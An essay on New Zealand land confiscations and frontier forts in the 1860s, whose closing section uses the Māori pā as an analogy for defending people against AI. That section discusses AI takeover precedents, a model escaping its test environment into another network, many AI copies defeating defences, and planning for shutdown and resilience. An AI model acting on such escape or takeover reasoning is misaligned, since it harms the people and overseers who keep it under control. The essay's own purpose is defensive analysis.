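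The government made plans for settlement before it had a law to support them. The New Zealand Gazette's *Land Settlement & Appointments* prints conditions for settlers on land in Taranaki between Omata and Tataraimaka, dated 16 July 1863, four days after Cameron crossed the Mangatāwhiri. The government promised to divide each settlement into at least 100 town allotments and 100 farm sections, and to build a stockade at its own expense. Pugsley quotes O'Malley's book on the wider plan, which was to settle part of the confiscated land "on military tenure" and sell the rest to pay for the war.

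### The law of December 1863

Parliament passed the New Zealand Settlements Act 1863 on 3 December. The word "confiscation" does not appear in it. The preamble gives the aim as bringing in "a sufficient number of settlers able to protect themselves and to preserve the peace". The process worked like this:

1. The governor and his ministers decided that a tribe, a section of it or "any considerable number thereof" had been in rebellion since 1 January 1863. They could then declare the district around those people's land to be subject to the Act.
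2. Within the district they chose sites for settlement and took whatever land they wanted for them. It became Crown land, "freed and discharged from all Title Interest or Claim of any person whomsoever".
3. They laid out towns and farms for military settlers, who had signed contracts to serve in return for land.
4. They could sell or lease what was left. The money went towards the cost of the war, the new settlements and compensation.
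5. People who had lost land could claim compensation in writing, within six months if they lived in the colony. A judge of a new Compensation Court decided who would get it and how much.

Nobody had to prove rebellion in court before the government took the land. The governor and his ministers appointed the judges who heard compensation claims and could dismiss them. Anyone who had fought the Crown since the start of 1863 lost the right to compensation, and so did anyone who had "aided assisted or comforted" a fighter or had failed to hand over weapons when ordered to. In a society of close kin groups, feeding a cousin might have been enough to lose that right. Owners who met every condition could at first receive only money, although later amendments allowed payment in land.

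Ward's *National Overview* (1997) examined the confiscations for the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates Māori claims that the Crown broke the Treaty. Ward thinks that Parliament probably had the power to pass the Act, but that many confiscations did not meet the Act's requirements.

The Royal Commission's *Confiscated Native Lands and Other Grievances* (1928) records the argument of a lawyer named Smith, who represented most of the Māori claimants. He said the Act let the government take only the land it needed for military settlement. The commissioners disagreed, because the Act also provided for other towns and farms. They were probably right about the wording, but Smith's figures weaken the claim that the government took the land for security. At his price of ten shillings an acre, the military settlers in the Waikato needed about 124,500 acres, or 14 per cent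 of what the Crown kept there.

### How much land the Crown took

The figures below are Ward's, rounded to the nearest thousand acres. He warns that officials often did not measure the land at the time and that some of the areas are still in dispute. Some rows do not add up, partly because Europeans had already bought some of the land.

| District | Acres first taken | Acres returned | Acres kept |
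|---|---|---|---|
| Waikato | 1,202,000 | 314,000 | 888,000 |
| Taranaki | 1,200,000 | 215,000 | 985,000, including purchases |
| Tauranga | 290,000 | 147,000 | 50,000, plus 93,000 in a compulsory sale |
| Eastern Bay of Plenty | 448,000 | 231,000 | 211,000 |
| Hawke's Bay (Mohaka–Waikare) | 270,000 | 200,000 | 52,000 |
| Wairoa | 250,000 | 157,000 | 43,000 |
| Poverty Bay | About 1,000,000 | 780,000 | 56,000 |

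Including the compulsory sale at Tauranga, the Crown kept nearly 2.4 million acres (about 960,000 hectares). Taranaki is the most uncertain part of that total. The Royal Commission counted 1,275,000 confiscated acres there, of which the government returned 256,000, bought 557,000 and kept 462,000 without payment. Treating the purchases as ordinary sales would be too generous to the Crown, because owners could hardly refuse a price for land that the government had already confiscated. In the early 1870s, for example, officials paid leading men in Taranaki to make it easier to survey such land.

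The government used different laws at Wairoa and Poverty Bay, where it pressed Māori to "cede" land. Meanwhile, it held Te Kooti and other men from the area prisoner on the Chatham Islands, far to the east. Because of the pressure involved, Ward sees no real difference between these cessions and the confiscations.

Many owners did not keep the returned land for long. It often came back under individual titles, which buyers could acquire one at a time, and sometimes it was not the owners' ancestral land. At Wairoa, buyers later acquired 146,000 of the 157,000 acres returned. At Tauranga, Māori still held about 43,000 of their 147,000 acres in 1908.

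Māori lost more land through the Native Land Court than through confiscation. The court replaced customary ownership with titles that people could sell, and Ward estimates that about 11 million acres passed to Europeans this way by 1899, more than four times what the Crown kept from the confiscations. The court also dealt with the land of iwi who had never fought the government or had fought for it. But confiscation mattered more to the outcome of the wars because it was quick and took the farmland that had supported the Crown's strongest opponents.

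### People who lost land without fighting

Māori at Māngere, Ihumātao and Pūkaki, near Auckland, lived beside the settlers and had relatives in the Waikato. In July 1863 officials told them to give up their weapons and swear allegiance to the Queen, or leave for the country beyond the Mangatāwhiri. Many of them were old or ill. Nearly all went rather than take an oath against their own kin, and settlers and colonial troops looted what they left behind. The government then treated them as rebels, confiscated about 3,700 acres of their land and kept nearly 2,000. The Royal Commission was ready to accept some confiscation in the Waikato, but it called this "a grave injustice".

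In north Taranaki, the confiscation line cut across Ngāti Tama territory, and Scoop's *Ngati Tama settlement becomes law* notes that fighting had not reached most of the areas where the government took land. Taranaki Iwi, the tribal organisation, describes military posts on the land of "loyalists and rebels alike". Robert Parris, the government's agent in the province, later agreed that the government had put military settlers on a block belonging to friendly Māori without paying them. The owners had left the land to please the government and had reportedly refused money for it.

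Ward writes that politicians in New Zealand and London knew from the start that confiscation districts would include the land of people who had not rebelled. The Compensation Courts were supposed to put this right, but they were slow and strict about procedure. By the end of the 1860s they had made awards for only about 6 per cent of the confiscated land in Taranaki.

Some of the Crown's most determined opponents lost much less. Government ministers complained in November 1864 that Grey planned to take nothing from Ngāti Maniapoto, Rewi's people, who had helped lead the war. The Royal Commission overlooked Rewi's own village of Kihikihi when it found that they had lost no territory, but most of their land lay farther south, beyond the army's last line. How much land a group lost depended more on whether the Crown could occupy it than on what the group had done.

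### Farms behind a line of forts

Māori defenders could abandon one pā and build another only while they had land behind them to live on. Prickett, in *British Army and Colonial Fortifications in North Taranaki, 1865-69*, argues that settling farmers on confiscated land denied Māori the resources to go on fighting and gave the settlers the land they had wanted. Land also brought in cash from crops and rents, which could pay for powder and lead.

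The Taranaki frontier moved forward in short stages. In December 1864 Grey told Cameron that he wanted to secure land for settlement as far south as the Stoney River. The next month more than 220 soldiers marched there unopposed and built a redoubt. Military settlers followed, and by spring surveyors had laid out a town at Ōkato and 50-acre farms. A blockhouse at Tataraimaka, with room for 25 men, protected farms behind the new line. Its permanent garrison soon left, and local settlers maintained it as a militia post. The last regular soldiers left the Stoney River in May 1867, and nobody manned the redoubt again.

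Settling armed farmers on confiscated land meant the Crown could hold it after Britain withdrew its regiments. A farmer who owned a rifle and 50 acres had his own reasons to stay, and he cost the government far less than a soldier. He also grew food on land that might otherwise have fed the Crown's opponents.

Other forts cut off the routes that Māori reinforcements used. Pukearuhe stood at the southern end of the White Cliffs, where the way into Taranaki from the north ran along a beach under cliffs 300 metres high. A force landed there in April 1865 to stop a Ngāti Maniapoto party that the settlers expected. Cameron had not ordered the landing and found out about it from the newspapers. Bad weather kept most of the force's supplies on the ship, leaving about 100 men with two bags of biscuit and some salt pork, and some Māori who had joined them went to get food from nearby gardens. But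 the post held, and closed the last of three routes into the area.

The Crown also destroyed food directly. Troops crossed Taranaki in 1865 and 1866, destroying villages, food stores, livestock and crops, according to a draft history by Parihaka (2017), a Taranaki community that later led peaceful resistance to the confiscations. People who still had land to plant could recover from such a raid in a season or two, but recovery was much harder once settlers had moved onto the land.

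Kawiti's and Puhirake's forts worked only if the British attacked them. *The Future of New Zealand War Sites and Landscapes* (Prickett, 2002) points out that a fort on confiscated land succeeded if nobody attacked it. Prickett's doctoral thesis, *The Archaeology of a military frontier* (1981), compares the system with earlier imperial frontiers and finds nothing unusual in its methods.

### What a count of forts can show

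Prickett's Department of Conservation catalogue of 505 fortifications lists 322 European and 183 Māori works. The Waikato had 59 European and 23 Māori works, and north Taranaki had 87 and 55. Many of the European works date from after the main fighting, when the government was holding land it had already taken. It maintained a fortified line in the Waikato for 20 years and built its last post, at Kāwhia, in 1883. By then Māori seldom had enough fighters to garrison a fixed position.

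The totals are less useful as a measure of strength. The catalogue counts the huge fort at Pāterangi as one entry and a blockhouse for 25 as another. It is also incomplete. Prickett thinks most of the missing works are Māori, because European writers recorded their own side's forts more often and the regular outlines of those forts are easier to find on the ground. Rifle pits are especially likely to be missing. Some of the Māori works had nothing to do with resisting the Crown, including those from the Puketapu feud and 14 from fighting between Māori on the East Coast in 1865. Māori allies of the government built others. A count of sites also cannot show how many forts were in use at once or whether they kept anyone out. In south Taranaki, such a frontier collapsed quickly in 1868.

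### Tītokowaru's War

Tītokowaru was a leader of Ngāruahine, in south Taranaki, and had fought in the earlier Taranaki campaigns. He declared 1867 a year of peace and travelled round the district urging people to accept that the war was over. But surveyors and settlers kept moving onto confiscated land, and his people faced losing the fields they lived on. At first his people took survey equipment, pulled down fences and stole livestock to persuade the settlers to leave. In June 1868 they killed three men who were cutting timber, and a new war began.

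Tītokowaru had about 60 fighters at the start, against a government force many times larger. He could not hold a line with so few, so he tried to make his opponents come to him. On 12 July his men raided the badly built redoubt at Turuturu-Mōkai and killed 10 of its 25 defenders. He also announced in a letter that he had begun to eat the flesh of white men, which frightened settlers well beyond the district.

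Lieutenant Colonel Thomas McDonnell, the government commander, responded by attacking Te Ngutu o te Manu, Tītokowaru's village in the forest. He lost his way but arrived on 7 September with about 360 men. Tītokowaru stayed in the pā with 20 fighters and sent 40 to rifle pits hidden in the bush around the clearing. McDonnell's men came under fire from three sides and could see almost nobody to shoot at. Von Tempsky, who had scouted Pāterangi for Cameron, died near the palisade. NZHistory puts the colonists' loss at more than 50 killed and wounded, not counting their Māori allies, and Tītokowaru's at three men.

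The aftermath was worse for the government than the battle. Hundreds of its men deserted or refused to re-enlist, and some of its Whanganui allies decided that Tītokowaru now had more mana, or authority, than the government did. The remaining troops gave up several posts and fell back to Pātea. The settlers had been willing to hold the frontier only while they thought they were safe there, and they left their farms for Whanganui.

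Success brought Tītokowaru more followers, and by November he had perhaps 150 to 200 fighters. Colonel George Whitmore, McDonnell's replacement, set out with 550 men to attack their new pā at Moturoa. About 200 of his Māori allies refused to enter the bush. In only four days there, the defenders had built about 100 metres of palisade across the approach, with a deep trench behind it. Like Despard at Ōhaeawai, Whitmore sent men against the palisade without first breaching it. The defenders let them come within 10 or 12 metres before firing. One defender died, while Whitmore reported 39 of his men killed, wounded or missing, though another officer claimed the true figure was 52.

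### The empty fort at Tauranga-ika

Tītokowaru then moved to within 29 kilometres of Whanganui and built his strongest fort, Tauranga-ika, which was about 135 metres long on each side. NZHistory's *Titokowaru's Tauranga-ika -pa* describes concave walls, strongpoints and a maze of trenches and shelters. Tītokowaru had time to finish it because Te Kooti, who had escaped from the Chathams, raided Poverty Bay in November, and Whitmore took part of the army there for five weeks. By the time Whitmore returned, about 400 fighters held Tauranga-ika and the government had gathered nearly 2,000 men around Whanganui.

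On 2 February 1869 Whitmore brought his troops up to the fort and camped 800 yards away, according to Cowan's *The New Zealand wars*, but by the next morning the fort was empty.

Whitmore could imagine no reason for this "except fear". NZHistory calls that very unlikely, and quotes his own admission that "no troops in the world could have hewn their way through" the defences. The defenders had also beaten government forces twice and had good reason to expect a third victory if he attacked, though they might more sensibly have worried about a siege. DigitalNZ's *The story of Tītokowaru 1868-69* lists adultery and war-weariness as the other explanations historians have debated.

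Tītokowaru could have lost the mana that held his followers together by having an affair with another chief's wife. Part of the evidence for the affair comes from Kimble Bent, a British Army deserter who lived with them. Bent is not an ideal witness, because he told his story decades later and his hosts had kept him out of most of their meetings. But his story helps explain why Tītokowaru's force largely broke up, whereas the garrisons of Meremere and Pāterangi left their forts to fight elsewhere. Most of his 400 fighters came from hapū that had joined him after Te Ngutu o te Manu, and they could leave as easily as they had come. Tiredness may have played a part, but it would not explain why they left on the night the enemy arrived.

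Whitmore pursued those who remained into the swamps at Ngaere in March. Tītokowaru escaped but gave up the war. He had shown that a few dozen fighters could empty a district of settlers, but the settlers now returned.

In north Taranaki, a Māori raid on Pukearuhe that February forced the government to leave the post for a time, but it did not reverse the settlement behind it. Prickett describes settlers transforming the province by 1870. Ten years later Te Whiti and Tohu, the leaders of Parihaka, were challenging the whole confiscation without weapons. In 1881 the government sent in troops, arrested both men and drove out many of their people. It returned some land as reserves, but put them under a public official who leased most of them to settlers at very low rents.

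### The King Country

After Ōrākau, British troops held a line from Pirongia to Cambridge, and the King's supporters withdrew south of it to what people soon called the King Country, most of it Ngāti Maniapoto land. Tāwhiao, the second Māori King, kept his headquarters at Tokangamutu. A large meeting there in January 1868 strengthened many of his supporters' opposition to surveys, roads, leases and gold mining. The government left them alone for most of the next two decades, and Prickett dates the end of the armed frontier to the 1880s, when Tāwhiao formally laid down his weapons. As late as 1881, a landowner near Matamata built a concrete tower as a lookout and refuge.

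The forts probably helped make this refuge possible by delaying Cameron. By the time the Crown might have advanced farther, the regiments were leaving and the colony had wars to fight elsewhere. But life in the refuge was hard on the Waikato people, who were living on other people's land near the farms they had lost.

It was also temporary. By 1899 owners in the King Country had lost about 1.2 million acres under the Native Land Acts, mostly after 1890. The Kīngitanga has lasted much longer. Unsettling's *'The Great War for New Zealand' Ten Years Later* (2026) describes the poukai, a series of gatherings that the Māori King or Queen has visited every year since the 1880s.

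### Apologies and repayment

The government did not seriously review the confiscations until the 1920s, and even then it told the Royal Commission to ignore any argument that people who had denied the Queen's sovereignty could claim the protection of the Treaty. The commissioners still found that Taranaki Māori had fought in self-defence and should not have lost any land. They thought the Waikato confiscation was excessive and the Tauranga one was fair. They recommended £5,000 a year for Taranaki and £3,000 for Waikato, which was less than 1 per cent of Smith's estimate of the Waikato land's value in the 1860s. Taranaki Iwi says that nobody discussed the Taranaki payment with its recipients, who considered it inadequate.

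In 2004 the Waitangi Tribunal rejected the claim that rebellion had justified the confiscation at Tauranga, according to Scoop's *Te Raupatu o Tauranga Moana report released*. The Tribunal had written in its 1996 Taranaki report, quoted by New Zealand Geographic, that "the war has never ended in Taranaki", because people there still could not live with dignity on their own lands.

In 1995 the Crown apologised to Waikato-Tainui, the iwi of the Waikato, for the invasion and the confiscations, and Queen Elizabeth II signed the settlement law in person. The settlement was worth NZ$170 million, or about $190 for each acre the Crown had kept, though later payments have added to it. Ngāti Tama received an apology and a settlement in 2003, and other Taranaki iwi have since reached their own. The Crown has paid these settlements in money and in land it still owns. It does not take land back from private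 owners, so most of the farms and towns that settlers built on confiscated land remain in private hands.

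## What the case suggests about human defences against AI

Several writers have used colonial conquest to think about how a more capable AI might take power from people, and most of them concentrate on the conquerors. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, notes that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and ruled it two years later. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire after arriving with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did. The invaders' technology was better, but not overwhelmingly better, and Kokotajlo infers that an AI would not need godlike powers to do something similar.

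Local allies made up much of the difference. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk Kokotajlo gave the same year, described conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory wins allies for the next battle. Critics replied that disease mostly explained the conquests. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might require a time of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three histories. Afonso's case supports him, since plague played no part in it, but Afonso wanted only ports, and both conquests of whole empires happened during epidemics.

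The Crown won in New Zealand with the larger army. Its Māori allies were a minority of its forces, though often a vital one. An AI might gain power by outnumbering people, as Cameron did, or by recruiting them, as Cortés did.

Claire Zabel's *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* compares the Aztecs, Māori and Aboriginal Australians, partly with AI in mind. She thinks a weaker side does better if the technological gap is small and if it quickly adopts the stronger side's tools, coordinates well, understands its opponent and makes clear that it can do its opponent real harm. But she found it very hard to say what the Aztecs should have done, even with centuries of hindsight.

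The New Zealand Wars only partly support her list. Grey offered generous terms in 1846 after the British had suffered heavy losses attacking the northern forts, but within eight weeks of their defeat at Gate Pā, British troops slaughtered Māori at Te Ranga. Adopting the stronger side's weapons also did harm, because iwi that acquired muskets first used them against their neighbours. Countries that fear one another's AI could likewise rush to build their own, and create the dangerous system sooner.

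Zabel mentions Māori fortifications in passing, but nobody seems to have used the gunfighter pā as a model for defending against AI, so the comparison here is an inference from the history. It has to cover two kinds of opponent: people who use AI to attack others, and an AI system that pursues its own goals against its operators' wishes. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns the first kind, and most of that comes from cybersecurity.

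### Practice with earlier weapons

Māori had fought one another with muskets for decades before British troops attacked a pā. People can get similar practice by working with today's AI before they face something stronger. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build working attacks that use them. Anthropic gave it first to selected defenders. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

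Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of these defenders. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to its engineers' skill at directing them and filtering out false leads. The engineers developed that skill through practice, as Māori fort builders did.

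Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders can now win "decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the developer has a fix.) This may be right for Firefox, but the number of bugs fixed doesn't show how many remain. Mozilla also has a full-time security team, which most hospitals and town councils lack.

Practice helped defenders more in the 1840s than it does against AI, because weapons changed slowly. A musket in 1845 worked much like one in 1820, so a chief who had learned to fortify against Ngāpuhi already knew most of what he needed. AI changes much faster. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that two models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023. Methods that work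 against one year's models may fail against the next year's.

### Attacks that people can see and survive

Kawiti's people could watch Despard build his road and place his guns. When the infantry charged, the defenders learned within minutes whether the fence worked. They had also learned from defeat when Kawiti's ambush failed at Puketutu.

Some AI attacks have been visible too. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists a 2025 spying campaign that AI conducted almost entirely by itself. In July 2026 a model got out of its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. Booz Allen, a consultancy, has a commercial interest in the danger, but these events are serious even without exaggeration. Such a list can include only attacks that somebody noticed and disclosed. An intruder who copies files may leave no obvious damage, and the victim may never find out whether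 a person or an AI was responsible.

Concealment is a more basic problem for the analogy. It protected the garrison at Gate Pā, but in a conflict with an AI it would probably protect the attacker. An AI with hostile goals would also have good reason to appear harmless until it expected to win, so its opponents might get no early battle like Puketutu to learn from.

People have so far survived the failures they know about. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a flood of critical vulnerabilities that some called "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been free for anyone to download in April. On 30 October he still largely believed this and expected people to muddle through, but he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced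 change in how the industry handles software.

That seems reasonable for ordinary software attacks. A company that loses a database can restore it and improve its defences, much as Kawiti could leave Ruapekapeka and go home. But the Kīngitanga could not replace the leaders it lost at Rangiriri. An engineered pandemic, or a lasting loss of control over essential infrastructure, could do much more harm by killing or disabling the people needed to recover. Muddling through successfully in October is weak evidence about such failures.

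### Cheap materials for both sides

Māori builders used earth, flax and local timber, while the British had to haul in iron guns, so attacking a pā usually took more effort than defending it.

Software attacks can now be very cheap. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Given security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, the model built working exploits for six versions of the browser at about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). As Lambert notes, the attack could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious website, though a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

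By this test, the way people repair software also has a weakness. The garrison at Ōhaeawai mended its fence at night, so the British could not easily see where it had been damaged. A developer who publishes a fix shows attackers where the hole was while everyone who has not installed the fix is still exposed. Working backwards from a fix to an attack used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do it for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it produced 8 attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

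Defenders can use cheap AI as well. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is perhaps the closest equivalent to local timber. AISI notes that users can run such a model privately and that its maker cannot change it or take it away. However, attackers can get the same model. Finding a flaw is also often the easy part of defence, because somebody still has to check the flaw, write a fix and persuade millions of people to install it.

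Some useful defences may be older than AI. An attacker cannot reach a backup through the internet if it is kept offline, and a pump with a hand-operated valve can keep working when its computer fails. These measures are easy to understand but take labour to maintain, as Māori trenches did. They will be harder to use in organisations that have dismissed the staff who knew the manual procedures.

### How much time defenders have

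Kawiti had about five and a half months to prepare between leaving Ōhaeawai and the start of the bombardment at Ruapekapeka. Software defenders have a comparable interval between the release of a powerful closed model, which its developer can monitor and restrict, and the arrival of a similar open-weight model. Policy writers sometimes call this interval an adaptation buffer.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how far open-weight models lag in cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's earlier estimates of the lag in general ability, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent one.

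| Source | Date or period | Ability measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January–September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
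| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

These figures come from different tests, so they do not establish a clear trend. AISI found that the gap had narrowed, but Lee and Barry's later estimate is at the top of AISI's range. Some of the tests are also artificial. AISI's simulated company networks had no active defenders, like the fence at Chatham on which the Royal Engineers tested their gunpowder.

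GLM-5.3 gives an idea of how one such interval ended. Z.ai announced the model in August 2026, about four months after Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the downloadable version by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, later found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The US government's AI testing centre, in an assessment published that month, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

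Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as having abilities like those of Mythos Preview, which would make the defenders' head start about five months. Lee and Barry's figure implies that GLM-5.3 only matched closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview, so the head start may have been somewhat longer. Either way, Mozilla had time to fix hundreds of bugs, but the head start was probably too short for some organisations with old equipment and small budgets.

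The lag helps only defenders who can get the closed model, or who benefit from the work of those who can. It does not apply to the newest closed models, which someone might steal or misuse. If one of them turned against its own developer, the developer would have no six-month warning from a more advanced model elsewhere.

Kawiti's pause also had a clear end, and the north had peace after Ruapekapeka. AI developers, by contrast, keep releasing stronger models while defenders are still repairing the flaws found with the previous ones. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency cybersecurity teams were already strained in October. The Kīngitanga had a similar difficulty because the same people had to hold its forts and plant its crops.

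### The withdrawal of HAWK

HAWK shows how well early testing can work. It was a proposed digital signature scheme, a mathematical method that lets a computer check who sent a message. Its designers wanted it to remain secure against future quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, kept it in its digital signature competition on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

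To recover a secret key in HAWK, an attacker had to find a hidden transformation between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of extra symmetry would reduce the problem to about half as many dimensions, but they did not know how to find one in HAWK. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview found one. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher who guided it was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography.

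The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK's small test version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected running time of 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The versions intended for real use were still impractical to break, but much weaker than their designers had thought. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day because the obvious repairs, such as doubling its parameters, would have made it uncompetitive.

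Nearly everything favoured the defenders. They had invited attacks, could check this attack by running it, and had weeks of private warning. Giving up HAWK was much like abandoning a fort that protected no village, because nobody's bank account depended on it and the competition had eight other candidates.

A hostile group that found the same weakness would have kept it secret, perhaps until banks and governments had adopted the scheme. Replacing it would then have meant changing software and devices worldwide. Human checking could also become a bottleneck. Anthropic's other main result was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Mythos Preview found that attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

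### Copies, reinforcements and counter-adaptation

After a failed assault, the Crown could replace its men and try another method. A capable AI would be more like the Crown's army than a single assault party, because anyone with enough computers can run many copies of it.

A defence that works very well against a single attack can fail against a large number of them. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and 100 copies of an AI each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 copies, it is about 95%.

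The calculation is too pessimistic if the copies all think alike, because one repair might then stop every copy, and the attacker would learn little from the hundredth attempt that it had not learned from the first. But copies can also divide up the work. In the HAWK project, one AI agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second worked out how to use it. The two then exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked.

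British commanders learned unevenly, and whatever the officers killed at Gate Pā had learned about attacking a pā was lost with them. A developer can give an improved method to every copy of an AI at once, and losing one copy destroys almost no knowledge. Defenders would therefore have less time to benefit from each success before attackers adapted to it.

An AI has a supply line, because it needs chips and electricity. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Governments know where most of the large data centres are, and people run them. This gives people an advantage that the Kīngitanga never had, since its raiders could attack carts on the Great South Road but could not reach the arsenals in Britain.

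This advantage may not last. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with the best models' performance within a year or less, so closing the big data centres would not remove older but still dangerous systems. It would also cut off hospitals, banks and others that had come to rely on the centres. Some people might also not want to close them. Kokotajlo suggests that the conflict could be between people with AI advisers and people without them, with the advisers gradually becoming the real rulers. Anyone who thought an AI was helping them against a local rival would have a reason to keep it running, much as some iwi had their own reasons to help the Crown.

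### Preparing to lose some of the forts

Most current proposals try to use the adaptation buffer better. AISI warns that defenders have only a short window, and notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve basic security and use AI in their defences. Booz Allen wants binding deadlines for critical infrastructure. Deadlines make sense when the window is a few months long, because an operator who postpones repairs until next year will miss it. Booz Allen also wants the United States to speed up its AI attack capabilities, but the experience of the Musket Wars makes that harder to recommend.

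Societal resilience is the broader aim of ensuring that people can keep living, and recover, when a defence fails. The loss of Pāterangi is a good argument for it, because the forts there were no use once Cameron had reached the farms behind them. A government that hardens its computer networks should also ask how people would get food, water, power and medical care if those networks stopped working. Stored food and spare transformers would make an AI's threats less powerful, though they will not defeat it.

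Kawiti's choice of site suggests a second rule, which is to avoid depending on any one position. A hospital can do without an infected system if it can isolate that system and carry on with paper records. But if every hospital in a country uses the same software and has no alternative, one failure could affect them all at once.

The garrison at Ōrākau could not arrange a water supply after the siege had begun, and an emergency plan for losing control of an AI would also need to be settled beforehand. Somebody must have the authority to disconnect a system, even if the decision is expensive and turns out to be wrong. Officials need a way to reach one another that does not run through the network under attack. Staff have to practise the manual procedures, and countries need to agree on whom to call when a system runs in several of them.

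Even with good preparation, resilience only gives defenders time, which helps only if they use it to become stronger or if the opponent becomes weaker. The Kīngitanga could have hoped for a weaker opponent if it had lasted until the British regiments left.

### Objections to the analogy

Writers can choose a historical case to suit their view of AI, such as Cortés to alarm people or Gate Pā to reassure them. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues more generally that stories are a poor way to predict the future because they are too specific and their chains of cause and effect are too simple.

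Kokotajlo replies that he did not cherry-pick, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and there were no other great empires there for the Spanish to fail against. He also predicted from those two cases that a third would exist, and found Afonso the same morning. This is a fair answer for the Americas, but his search was brief. When someone asked him about failed conquistadors after his talk, he guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had found little and starved, and said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world.

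His cases therefore show that a small force can conquer a large society, but not how often it happens. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tries to estimate risks from whole classes of past events, while accepting that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The New Zealand case can't give us a probability either. It is more useful for identifying ways a good defence can fail, which we can then check against AI directly. For instance, we can confirm that software is easy to copy without relying on evidence from Gate Pā.

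A second objection is that British commanders were people with budgets, critics and sometimes doubts. Zabel adds that by the time of the Treaty, a humanitarian movement had made some people in Britain uneasy about colonisation. An AI might feel no such pressure and have no reason to withdraw.

Part of this objection implies a greater danger, because defenders against AI would lack one of the few things that helped Māori in the long run. But an AI would face limits of its own, at least at first. It would need computing power that people pay for, and it might have to compete with other AI systems. People who use AI to attack others are still constrained by money, law and politics, so the analogy fits them better than it fits an AI that no longer needs human help.

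The third and most hopeful objection is that humans build AI systems, whereas Māori had no say in how Britain recruited its soldiers, what orders it gave them or whether it sent them at all. Humans can decide what to train, test it before release, try to give it acceptable goals and refuse to build it if they cannot.

This difference means that the pā is a model only for what to do if prevention fails. But many developers build AI, and one company's careful training does not change another company's model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in one safety evaluation. A developer cannot recall a model like that after releasing it for download. The power to shape AI beforehand therefore protects people only as far as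 developers, or their governments, agree to use it.
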